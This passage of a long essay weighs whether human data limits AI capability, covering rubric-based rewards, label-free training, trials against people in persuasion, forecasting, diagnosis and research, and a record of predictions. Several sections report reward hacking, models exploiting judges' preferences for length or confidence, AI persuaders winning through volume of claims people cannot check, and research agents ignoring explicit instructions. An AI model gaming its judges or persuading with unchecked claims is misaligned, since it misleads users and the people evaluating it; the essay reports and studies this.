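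Better rubrics reduce the problem. *Chasing the Tail* describes a method in which a model compares two excellent answers, identifies how they differ and adds that difference to the rubric. Repeating this with varied pairs raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger reference model from 21.7 to 34.4 percent on health questions and from 37.2 to 49.6 percent on finance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, but scores on two professional benchmarks also rose.

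All of these studies lack an independent measure of quality. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, but it could share blind spots with the judges it was checking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger model as the reference, warns that its scores are not ground truth. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, partly avoid this problem by planting known biases in a judge, so they can see when a model starts to exploit one. Real biases may be harder to detect.

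### Rewards without labels

Some developers use no judge and instead reward a model for answers that match the majority of its own attempts, or for answers it gives with high confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several such methods and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. They prove that these rewards make a model more likely to give the answers it was already inclined to give, which helps only when its confident answers tend to be right.

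*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong majority answers. Each round of training makes them more common, which makes the next round's labels less accurate. Removing the wrong labels made training stable. The number of problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. It attributes this to habits that affect every answer, such as a favourite number, which all the problems reinforce at once. Researchers still disagree about when majority votes can safely replace a verifier. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that it depends on whether the errors across a batch of problems push the model in the same direction.

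For essays and other tasks without a majority answer, *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the structure of a model's written reasoning. A program groups similar steps and gives a higher reward when the groups are closely connected, without checking the final answer. On WildBench, a set of open-ended requests from real users, this training raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 29.9 to 40.3, compared with 30.3 after training on preference labels. But models graded those answers, and the scores varied with the grader. The reward also doesn't measure whether the model's advice is good, so the gain probably came from better use of what the model already knew.

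### Results that arrive late

Grounded rewards, such as sales from an advertisement or a patient's recovery, can correct a judge's mistakes, but they are often slow and noisy. If a new advertisement raises the purchase rate from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, a standard trial needs about 80,000 customers for each version to detect the difference reliably. A model learning by RL would have to compare thousands of versions.

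Outcomes can also mislead, because a model that advises on mild cases will have more recoveries than one that advises on severe cases, whatever the quality of the advice. A fair reward therefore requires assigning patients at random. Using early signs to predict recovery would shorten the wait, but the predictions would also be an imperfect measure of the advice.

### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

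Developers would need fewer judges if practice on mathematics and code also improved writing and advice. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training copies of one 4-billion-weight base model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's replies to open-ended requests over those of a reference model:

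| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a good deal, but much less than training on conversation did. Many more problems would probably not close the gap, because another model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts reached only 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval. Conversation training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. The comparison somewhat favours the reward model, which was trained to predict preferences, because both conversation tests measure them. Some of the gain from mathematics training may also come from a base model learning to give a proper answer at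 all.

Studies that started from models with more prior training found less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly released RL models with the models they were trained from. Average accuracy was 2.87 points higher in the fields covered by their RL training and 3.19 points lower elsewhere. In the team's own experiments, training on mathematics or code improved the other but did not help with law, finance or medicine. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models and found that only some carried their gains in mathematics over to other tasks. The law and medicine benchmarks in *Breaking Barriers* have answer keys, so they test whether skills carry over to unfamiliar subjects but don't measure whether a model's open-ended advice improves.

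Developers can combine verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which the combination worked better than either did alone.

### How far judgement can take a model

Judging is often easier than doing, so a model could learn to write better answers than its judge can. Suppose a model learns to write answers like the ones the imperfect judge chose from each set of 16, and the process then repeats. If the judge's correlation stayed at 0.5 and the answers stayed equally varied, three rounds would raise the average by 2.65 standard deviations, above 99.6 percent of the original answers, without the judge writing any answers itself. A rubric can extend this by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped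 judge models of every size identify the answer that doctors had approved.

But the correlation is unlikely to stay at 0.5 as the answers improve. Once the judge can no longer tell better answers from worse ones, the correlation is zero, and choosing from a million answers gains no more than choosing from two. Training still changes the model after that point, because the judge scores some answers higher for their length, tone or confidence, and the model learns to write more answers like those.

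The limit therefore depends on the task. An editor may recognise a better ending to a story immediately, but a board of directors may need ten years to find out which of two strategies was better. Mistakes that experts share are even harder to detect. If doctors wrongly believe that a treatment works, their rubrics will penalise a model that advises against it, and a panel of models trained on medical textbooks will probably penalise it too. Only patient outcomes could show that the model was right.

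## Trials against people in persuasion, forecasting, medicine, writing and research

Many tasks that no program can check still have results that people can measure afterwards, such as whether a stranger donates money or whether a predicted event happens. Researchers can use these results to test the feedback version of the objection, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's answers.

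### Persuading strangers by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

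The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people towards the assigned policy, compared with the control group:

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) |
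|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. No individual in these groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

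The AI's lead came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI when it was held to roughly human length and speed. With these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

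A model can gain an advantage by writing faster than people without knowing anything they don't, which is consistent with every version of the objection. But even when slowed down, the AI did as well as coached champions and far better than the online workers. That is hard to reconcile with the target version, under which a model should argue about as well as its average source.

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of 14.7 pence is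 better established.

The main weakness is that the setting differs from ordinary canvassing. Canvassers usually meet people in person, where presenting many facts may be less welcome, and participants in a paid survey have already agreed to the conversation. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither side's effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months.

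Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Attitude change would be a fast and measurable reward for RL, but it would therefore do little to train a model to be truthful.

### Forecasting events

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a platform where people assign probabilities to future events, such as whether an American state will restrict the building of data centres. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

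Entrants in a forecasting tournament submit their predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers can't leak as they can with an exam. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, calls such tournament results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

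Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

Here each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50 percent and the Pros gave it 60 percent, the bots score −18. Metaculus and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, report these averages:

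| Round | Bots' average score against the Pros | Pros ahead by more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots went from clearly worse to roughly level in about a year. But the spring round had only 99 shared questions, so the true gap could have been anywhere from almost five points in the Pros' favour to more than two in the bots'. Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Pooling probably removed more error from the bots' forecasts than from the Pros', but only when the bots were good; a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

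*ForecastBench*, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute extrapolated to compare them with newer systems.

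Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself warns that its own extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also cites a large lead for Metaculus's Pros, but the 2026 rounds no longer support that claim.

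A more serious doubt is that AI systems may copy the market. On some ForecastBench questions, they see the current price on a prediction market, which already combines many people's judgements. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of 11 August, no forecaster with enough resolved questions, superforecasters included, had reliably beaten the price. On these questions, parity may therefore mean that AI systems and superforecasters both do about as well as the market, not that the AI systems add information that the price lacks.

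Copying can't explain results on questions without a market price, such as those generated from economic or weather data. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary list for such questions. Looking up a lot of data helps on these questions, and models do it very quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author, a forecaster, a week. One system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board.

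The evidence is weakest for conditional questions, which ask about the effects of a choice, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because no one can observe what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

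### Diagnosing from written cases and hospital records

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested an AI system called CaBot on puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the journal, an expert physician explains how they would reach a diagnosis in each case. Five internal medicine doctors compared CaBot's discussion of each case with the expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated CaBot's discussions higher on overall diagnostic quality, justifications, citations and ability to engage a learner.

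The doctors identified the author correctly in only 26 percent of their 62 attempts. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so they could apparently tell the two kinds of text apart but were wrong about which kind a machine would write. The ratings measure how good a written argument looked to other doctors. A persuasive discussion can still reach the wrong diagnosis, so the ratings alone would be weak evidence of diagnostic skill.

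Hospital records are a more realistic test. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on the records of 154 patients treated at a Chinese hospital in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 named the main diagnosis correctly in 90.0 percent of cases, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86.0 percent, and the junior doctors in 77.5 percent. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't show how senior doctors would have done.

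In real care, someone has to decide which questions to ask, notice that a patient looks worse than they claim, and order the right tests. In a journal case or a hospital record, people have already done much of this work, and the model cannot use details that nobody wrote down. Neither result therefore shows that a model could replace the doctor who first sees the patient.

A model also cannot outscore people if a study treats their judgments as the right answers. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* used data on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, whose doctors had rated the urgency of each case on arrival. The best models chose the same rating as the doctors 61.7 percent of the time. Because the doctors' ratings counted as correct, the study would have recorded an error if a model recognised an emergency that a doctor had missed. This limit comes from the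 scoring and would apply however the model was trained.

### Writing for different readers

Writing quality has no objective measure comparable to a donation or a confirmed diagnosis. Sales reflect an author's fame and marketing as well as quality, so most assessments depend on readers' opinions. In *AI #196* (November 2026), the AI commentator Zvi called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. This is one experienced reader's opinion, not a blind trial, and people may judge a text more harshly when they know a machine wrote it.

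The persuasion and diagnosis trials give more favourable but indirect evidence. Participants in the fundraising experiment found the model more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and the doctors liked CaBot's prose. But these people wanted a pleasant conversation or a clear account of one case. Neither trial tested whether a model could hold a reader's attention through a novel or write in a distinctive style.

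A blind comparison with professional writers would need both expert and lay judges, because the two groups may want different things. Someone who reads one story may enjoy a final image that an editor has already seen in many others. If lay readers preferred the model and editors preferred the professional, the result would depend on which group was asked. The choice of judges also matters in training, because a reward model is trained to predict the preferences of the people who rated the answers.

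### Answering open research questions

An expert reading research needs to know whether its conclusions are true and worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, then asked researchers who had written them to grade the results. One paper examined how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other looked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents could not find the answers online.

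Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

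The agents lacked judgement about which results were good enough. Their initial ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after the first failures. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

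The agents also asked other AI programs to review their drafts. The reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents mostly added caveats to their claims instead of running a better experiment. Both graders found the papers hard to read, even after the rewrite that Kirgis and colleagues requested.

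Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases probably don't explain the low scores, because the agents' own reviewer rejected the papers too. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions when run with different agent software. More capable models have come out since, so the result describes what agents could do in mid-2026.

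OpenAI's own figures also show its agents needing human direction. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says it has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents succeeded more often as 2026 went on, but over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

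The company made this measurement itself, using an AI classifier, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It did not compare the agents with people, and a junior researcher given a day's assignment might well ask a supervisor a question. The figure also does not show how many of the agents would have failed without help. But it suggests that people were still supplying some of the judgement that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked.

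### Whether models do better where answers come quickly

If the feedback version is right, models should do best where the world gives quick and clear answers, and worst where only opinion is available. The best comparisons fit this order loosely:

| Field | What shows who was right | How models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A new rating or a donation, within minutes | Ahead of champions and professionals in text chats |
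| Forecasting | The event itself, after weeks or months | About level with the best forecasters |
| Medicine | A confirmed diagnosis, often within days, and the patient's recovery, which is slow and has many causes | Ahead of junior doctors on hospital records |
| Writing | Readers' opinions, which may conflict | Unsettled |
| AI research | Expert review, then years of use by others | Well below the standard of a leading conference |

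Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because the bots closed most of the gap even though forecasting questions took about as long to resolve in 2026 as in 2025. Their developers don't have to wait for new events. They can give a system only the news available on a past date and score its forecasts against what happened next. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of parity based on such tests, since information about the outcome can leak into them. Past questions can still be useful for practice, even when they are poor evidence that a system has beaten people. Old medical records also contain many diagnoses that doctors have since confirmed, so a model can learn quickly from answers that took years to collect.

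The research agents had the opposite problem. They got a result from each experiment within hours, but they could not tell from it whether the experiment was worth running or whether a failed idea deserved another attempt. A quick result is useful for training only if it measures the decision the model has to get right. In mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a proof is finished, models have solved problems that no human had solved.

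The length of the task may matter just as much. A persuasive chat lasted about 14 minutes, while a research project lasted six days. Fields where answers are slow or unclear also tend to have the longest tasks. Special training on answers that arrive quickly explains little of the persuasion results, because Hackenburg and colleagues used existing commercial models and prompted them to persuade with information. Much of the advantage came from how fast the models wrote.

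### Other explanations for the weak results

One possible reason for the research agents' poor judgement is that developers can reward a model in training for code that runs, but have no comparable test of whether a research direction is worth another week of work. AI reviewers might provide such a test, since they noticed many of the right problems. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

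The agents may also have lacked context. The researchers had thought about their questions for months, and much of what a researcher knows about failed attempts is never published. An agent given only the question may give up on an idea because it doesn't know that the first attempt usually fails. Doctors have a similar advantage when they can see the patient and the model has only the notes. This explanation is compatible with the information version, because the cause would be missing information, not the way the model was trained.

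Limited memory is a third possible explanation. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, when to seek reviews and how many pages to write. Over several days, as in a long ARC-AGI-3 game, the earliest text may no longer fit in the model's context window. But an agent can also break a rule that is still in its context window, so the lapses alone don't prove that memory failed.

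Finally, some weak results may come from how performance was measured. In the triage study, a model could not get credit for being right when a doctor was wrong. Researchers who did the original work may undervalue an approach that differs from their own, and readers who dislike machine-written prose may rate it lower regardless of its quality.

These explanations imply different remedies, but the trials mostly don't show which are correct. The second run of the research experiment used both a different model and different agent software. Its failures were similar, which makes a fault in one particular program a less likely cause, but training, context and memory all remain possible causes. Neither the trials nor the contests can separate the effect of imitation from that of RL.

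Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause, because they slowed the AI down while keeping its task and opponents the same. A research trial could also change one thing at a time, giving some agents the authors' notes on failed attempts, others a better record of their own work, and others advice from an experienced researcher whenever they were about to abandon an idea. The problem would be a lack of context if only the notes helped, or of judgement if only the advice did. Judgement is the ability that developers have the most trouble rewarding.

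## What was predicted, and how it turned out

In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The human-data ceiling is a later form of this idea, in which the limit comes from the training data instead of people's orders.

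Arthur Samuel of IBM reported an early test in 1959. Given the rules of checkers and an incomplete list of board features that might matter, his program learned in eight to ten hours of practice to play better than he could. Samuel still agreed with Lovelace. In 1960, replying to Norbert Wiener, who had warned that people could lose control of learning machines, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Since the program played better than he did, this holds only if everything that follows from its instructions counts as having been put in. Defenders of the information version likewise count theorems as already contained in the axioms.

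Optimists of the period also predicted badly. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. The theorem took until 1996, if the computer proof that year of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, counts as important.

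### Language models from 2020 to 2024

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the objection for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages. It can pass for an islander in small talk, but it can't usefully advise one who must fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Four days after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that he was a stochastic parrot too, and so was everybody else, as Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* recounts.

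Current models give sensible advice about bears, so Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment was a poor guide to what models would write. Their main claim was that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. Test scores can't refute that claim if good answers don't count as evidence that a system has learned meaning. Altman's reply is just as hard to test.

Samuel Bowman argued the opposite in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), where he wrote that human performance on a task isn't an upper bound on a model's performance. He reasoned that models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and that developers often go beyond imitation by adding RL, which can reward a good answer without a person having to demonstrate it.

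In 2024, the worry shifted to the supply of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. That December, Ilya Sutskever told an AI conference that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end". He compared human data to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. Like Silver and Sutton's argument from scarcity, these predictions concern how fast models improve, not how capable they can become.

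The optimists of 2024 gave dates for their predictions. In April, Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would arrive "probably next year, within two years". In June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 required only that existing trends continue in a straight line. He knew about the shortage of data and expected developers to get around it with synthetic data and RL.

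### LeCun's position

Yann LeCun's objection is a form of the information version. He thinks text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, so no amount of it will be enough. He has ruled out more in some statements than in others.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of the year. In February 2023, he called language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. In March 2025, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). That claim doesn't rule out reaching it by adding something to a language model.

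LeCun left Meta in late 2025. At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that this type of technology was "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, translated from French). This claim is broader than his March 2025 statement because it covers the technology itself, not only its scale.

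LeCun's 2022 example was the easiest to check, and it turned out to be wrong. That doesn't refute the general claim, because one fact about tables is a tiny part of what a person knows about objects. But he chose the example to show what text could never teach, and the model either found the fact in the text or inferred it from other things there.

### Sutton's interview and Patel's reply

Richard Sutton raised a more basic objection in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). A language model learns from records of what people did in various situations, and the implied lesson is to do the same. In Sutton's view, this teaches it to predict what a person would say, not what will happen.

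He said such a model has no goal. When Patel suggested next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton replied that a goal has to concern the outside world, and predicting a token changes nothing in it. He also said the model has no ground truth, because an ordinary conversation doesn't show what the right thing to say was. Sutton concluded that human text can't even supply useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and a guess is only useful to a learner that can find out whether it was right.

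The model also does not learn from consequences. If asked how a user will respond, it will give an answer, but its weights stay the same if the user then does something else. Patel pointed out that models often identify a mistake and change approach partway through a problem. Sutton did not count this as learning because he meant a lasting change in response to an unexpected event.

When Patel brought up the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a prover has the goal of finding a proof and works out the consequences of known assumptions, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it. He made this exception before models solved open problems in 2026, so those proofs don't contradict what he said in the interview.

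His account fits a base model well. It fits a model trained with RLVR much less well, because a verifier supplies both a goal and a ground truth during training. His account still applies to such a model in one respect, since its weights usually stop changing when training ends.

Patel published his answer on 4 October 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He argued that imitation and RL are not opposites. Imitation is RL with a very short horizon, in which each episode is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose that a model earns a reward of 1 whenever the token it draws matches the next token in the text, $x_t$. Its expected reward is the probability it gives that token, and

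$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_t) = p_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary next-token update multiplied by the token's current probability. The two methods therefore push the weights in the same direction for any single token, but they lead to different models over many texts. In the Canberra example, next-token prediction teaches the model to give Canberra a probability of 60 percent and Sydney 40 percent. A model that writes each city at those rates matches the text 52 percent of the time, while one that always writes Canberra matches it 60 percent of the time, so RL would favour the second. Both methods still reward the model for agreeing with people, and the model's token has no effect on what comes next, which was Sutton's point.

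Patel's practical argument is stronger. RL on base models produced systems that won Olympiad medals and wrote whole applications, and nobody knows how to train a model to do this from random weights. Starting from a model of what people say helped because it made the first successes likely enough for RL to reward. Patel borrowed Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He also noted that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human games. AlphaZero did better without them, and Patel concluded that human data is not necessarily harmful but helps little once there is enough computing power.

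He conceded to Sutton that models need far more examples than people do, depend on a limited supply of human data, and don't keep learning on the job. He also accepted that the tasks in RLVR are largely "human furnished playgrounds". He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build systems that follow Sutton's design.

The disagreement had narrowed by 2026. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" in principle, but that people attached to human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. He put language models at 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. His co-founder Khurram Javed said that developers could pre-train models as much as they liked, but that he objected to stopping the learning afterwards.

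### Three companies built on the objection

Investors have put more than $2 billion into companies whose founders think today's language models are not enough. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn describes as Europe's largest seed investment ever. Silver compares human data to fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. He wants a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", in a phrase from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The company had no established product when it raised the money, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). It does not appear to have published a paper or released a system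 by December 2026.

Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab launched in July 2026. Its long-term aim is an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, which *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) describes as a hope for "one day". The immediate problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one new example can damage much of what it had already learned. To address this, Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when the network trains on something new. He also proposes continually adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the random variety the network began with.

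The second part is an algorithm called continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, before Oak Lab existed. The company seems to have released nothing newer. Javed doubts that anyone could add these methods to an existing language model, since a network has to learn how to learn from the start. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, so outsiders may learn little from early results.

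LeCun's AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It works on world models using JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a design that builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* summarises a TechCrunch report in which co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable.

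LeCun has published more than the founders of the other two companies. On 18 November 2026, he, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku released a preprint called *Counterfactual World Models*, which Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes. In its example, an unknown current pushes a boat off course. The preprint proves that a world model trained only on what happened, however much data it has, lacks the information to determine where the boat would have gone in the same current if it had steered differently.

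Its solution is to use the observed result. In the simplest case, suppose the model expects a boat steering north to travel 10 km north, but the boat also ends up 3 km to the east. The current must account for the 3 km, so if the boat had steered west, it would have ended up 7 km to the west instead of 10. In four physics simulators, this kind of correction raised the share of variation the model explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent, with no retraining. The correction works only under certain physical conditions.

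The proof is interesting here because the limit it describes comes from training data but has nothing to do with human authors. A model built to avoid the weaknesses of text has its own gap, which the preprint closes with one new observation and an assumption about physics. The preprint doesn't compare the model with language models, so it doesn't support the claim that language models are a dead end. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU Center for Data Science, 2026) reports that LeCun also worked with New York University researchers on a world model that adjusts when its predictions fail during planning. It is unclear whether either project belongs to AMI Labs.

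### The record

The same rules apply to both sides in the table. A prediction counts as wrong only if it was specific enough to fail and then failed.

| Who and when | Claim | Could anyone test it? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843 | The Analytical Engine cannot originate anything | Only with a definition of "originate" | Nobody built the engine. Later machines have found proofs that no person had |
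| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will be chess champion and prove an important new theorem within ten years | Yes | Wrong by almost 30 years |
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table under it | Yes | Wrong within a year |
| Bowman, April 2023 | Human performance isn't an upper bound for language models | Yes | Right in programming contests and some mathematics |
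| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | Roughly | Wrong. In March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, whose games people can solve |
| Villalobos and colleagues, June 2024 | Developers will use all public human text between 2026 and 2032 | Partly, because companies keep their data secret | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 if trends continue | Yes, with an agreed definition | Not yet due |
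| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | Knowledge from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" | Not as worded, without a level or a date | Undecided for human data alone. Wrong if it meant language models in general |
| Sutton, September 2025 | Systems that learn from experience will replace language models | Yes, but he gave no date | Has not happened |
| Patel, October 2025 | Language models will reach AGI first | Yes, with an agreed definition | Open |
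| Sutton, June 2026 | Generative AI cannot make real discoveries, because it cannot evaluate its own output | Yes | Wrong for models that use a proof checker. Undecided for models without one |
| LeCun, September 2026 | Language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence | Not without a definition of "human-like" | Open |

Sutton's June 2026 claim comes from The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems that were open when a mathematician chose them. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so the model had to find one worth submitting, even if Sutton could answer that Lean did the evaluating.

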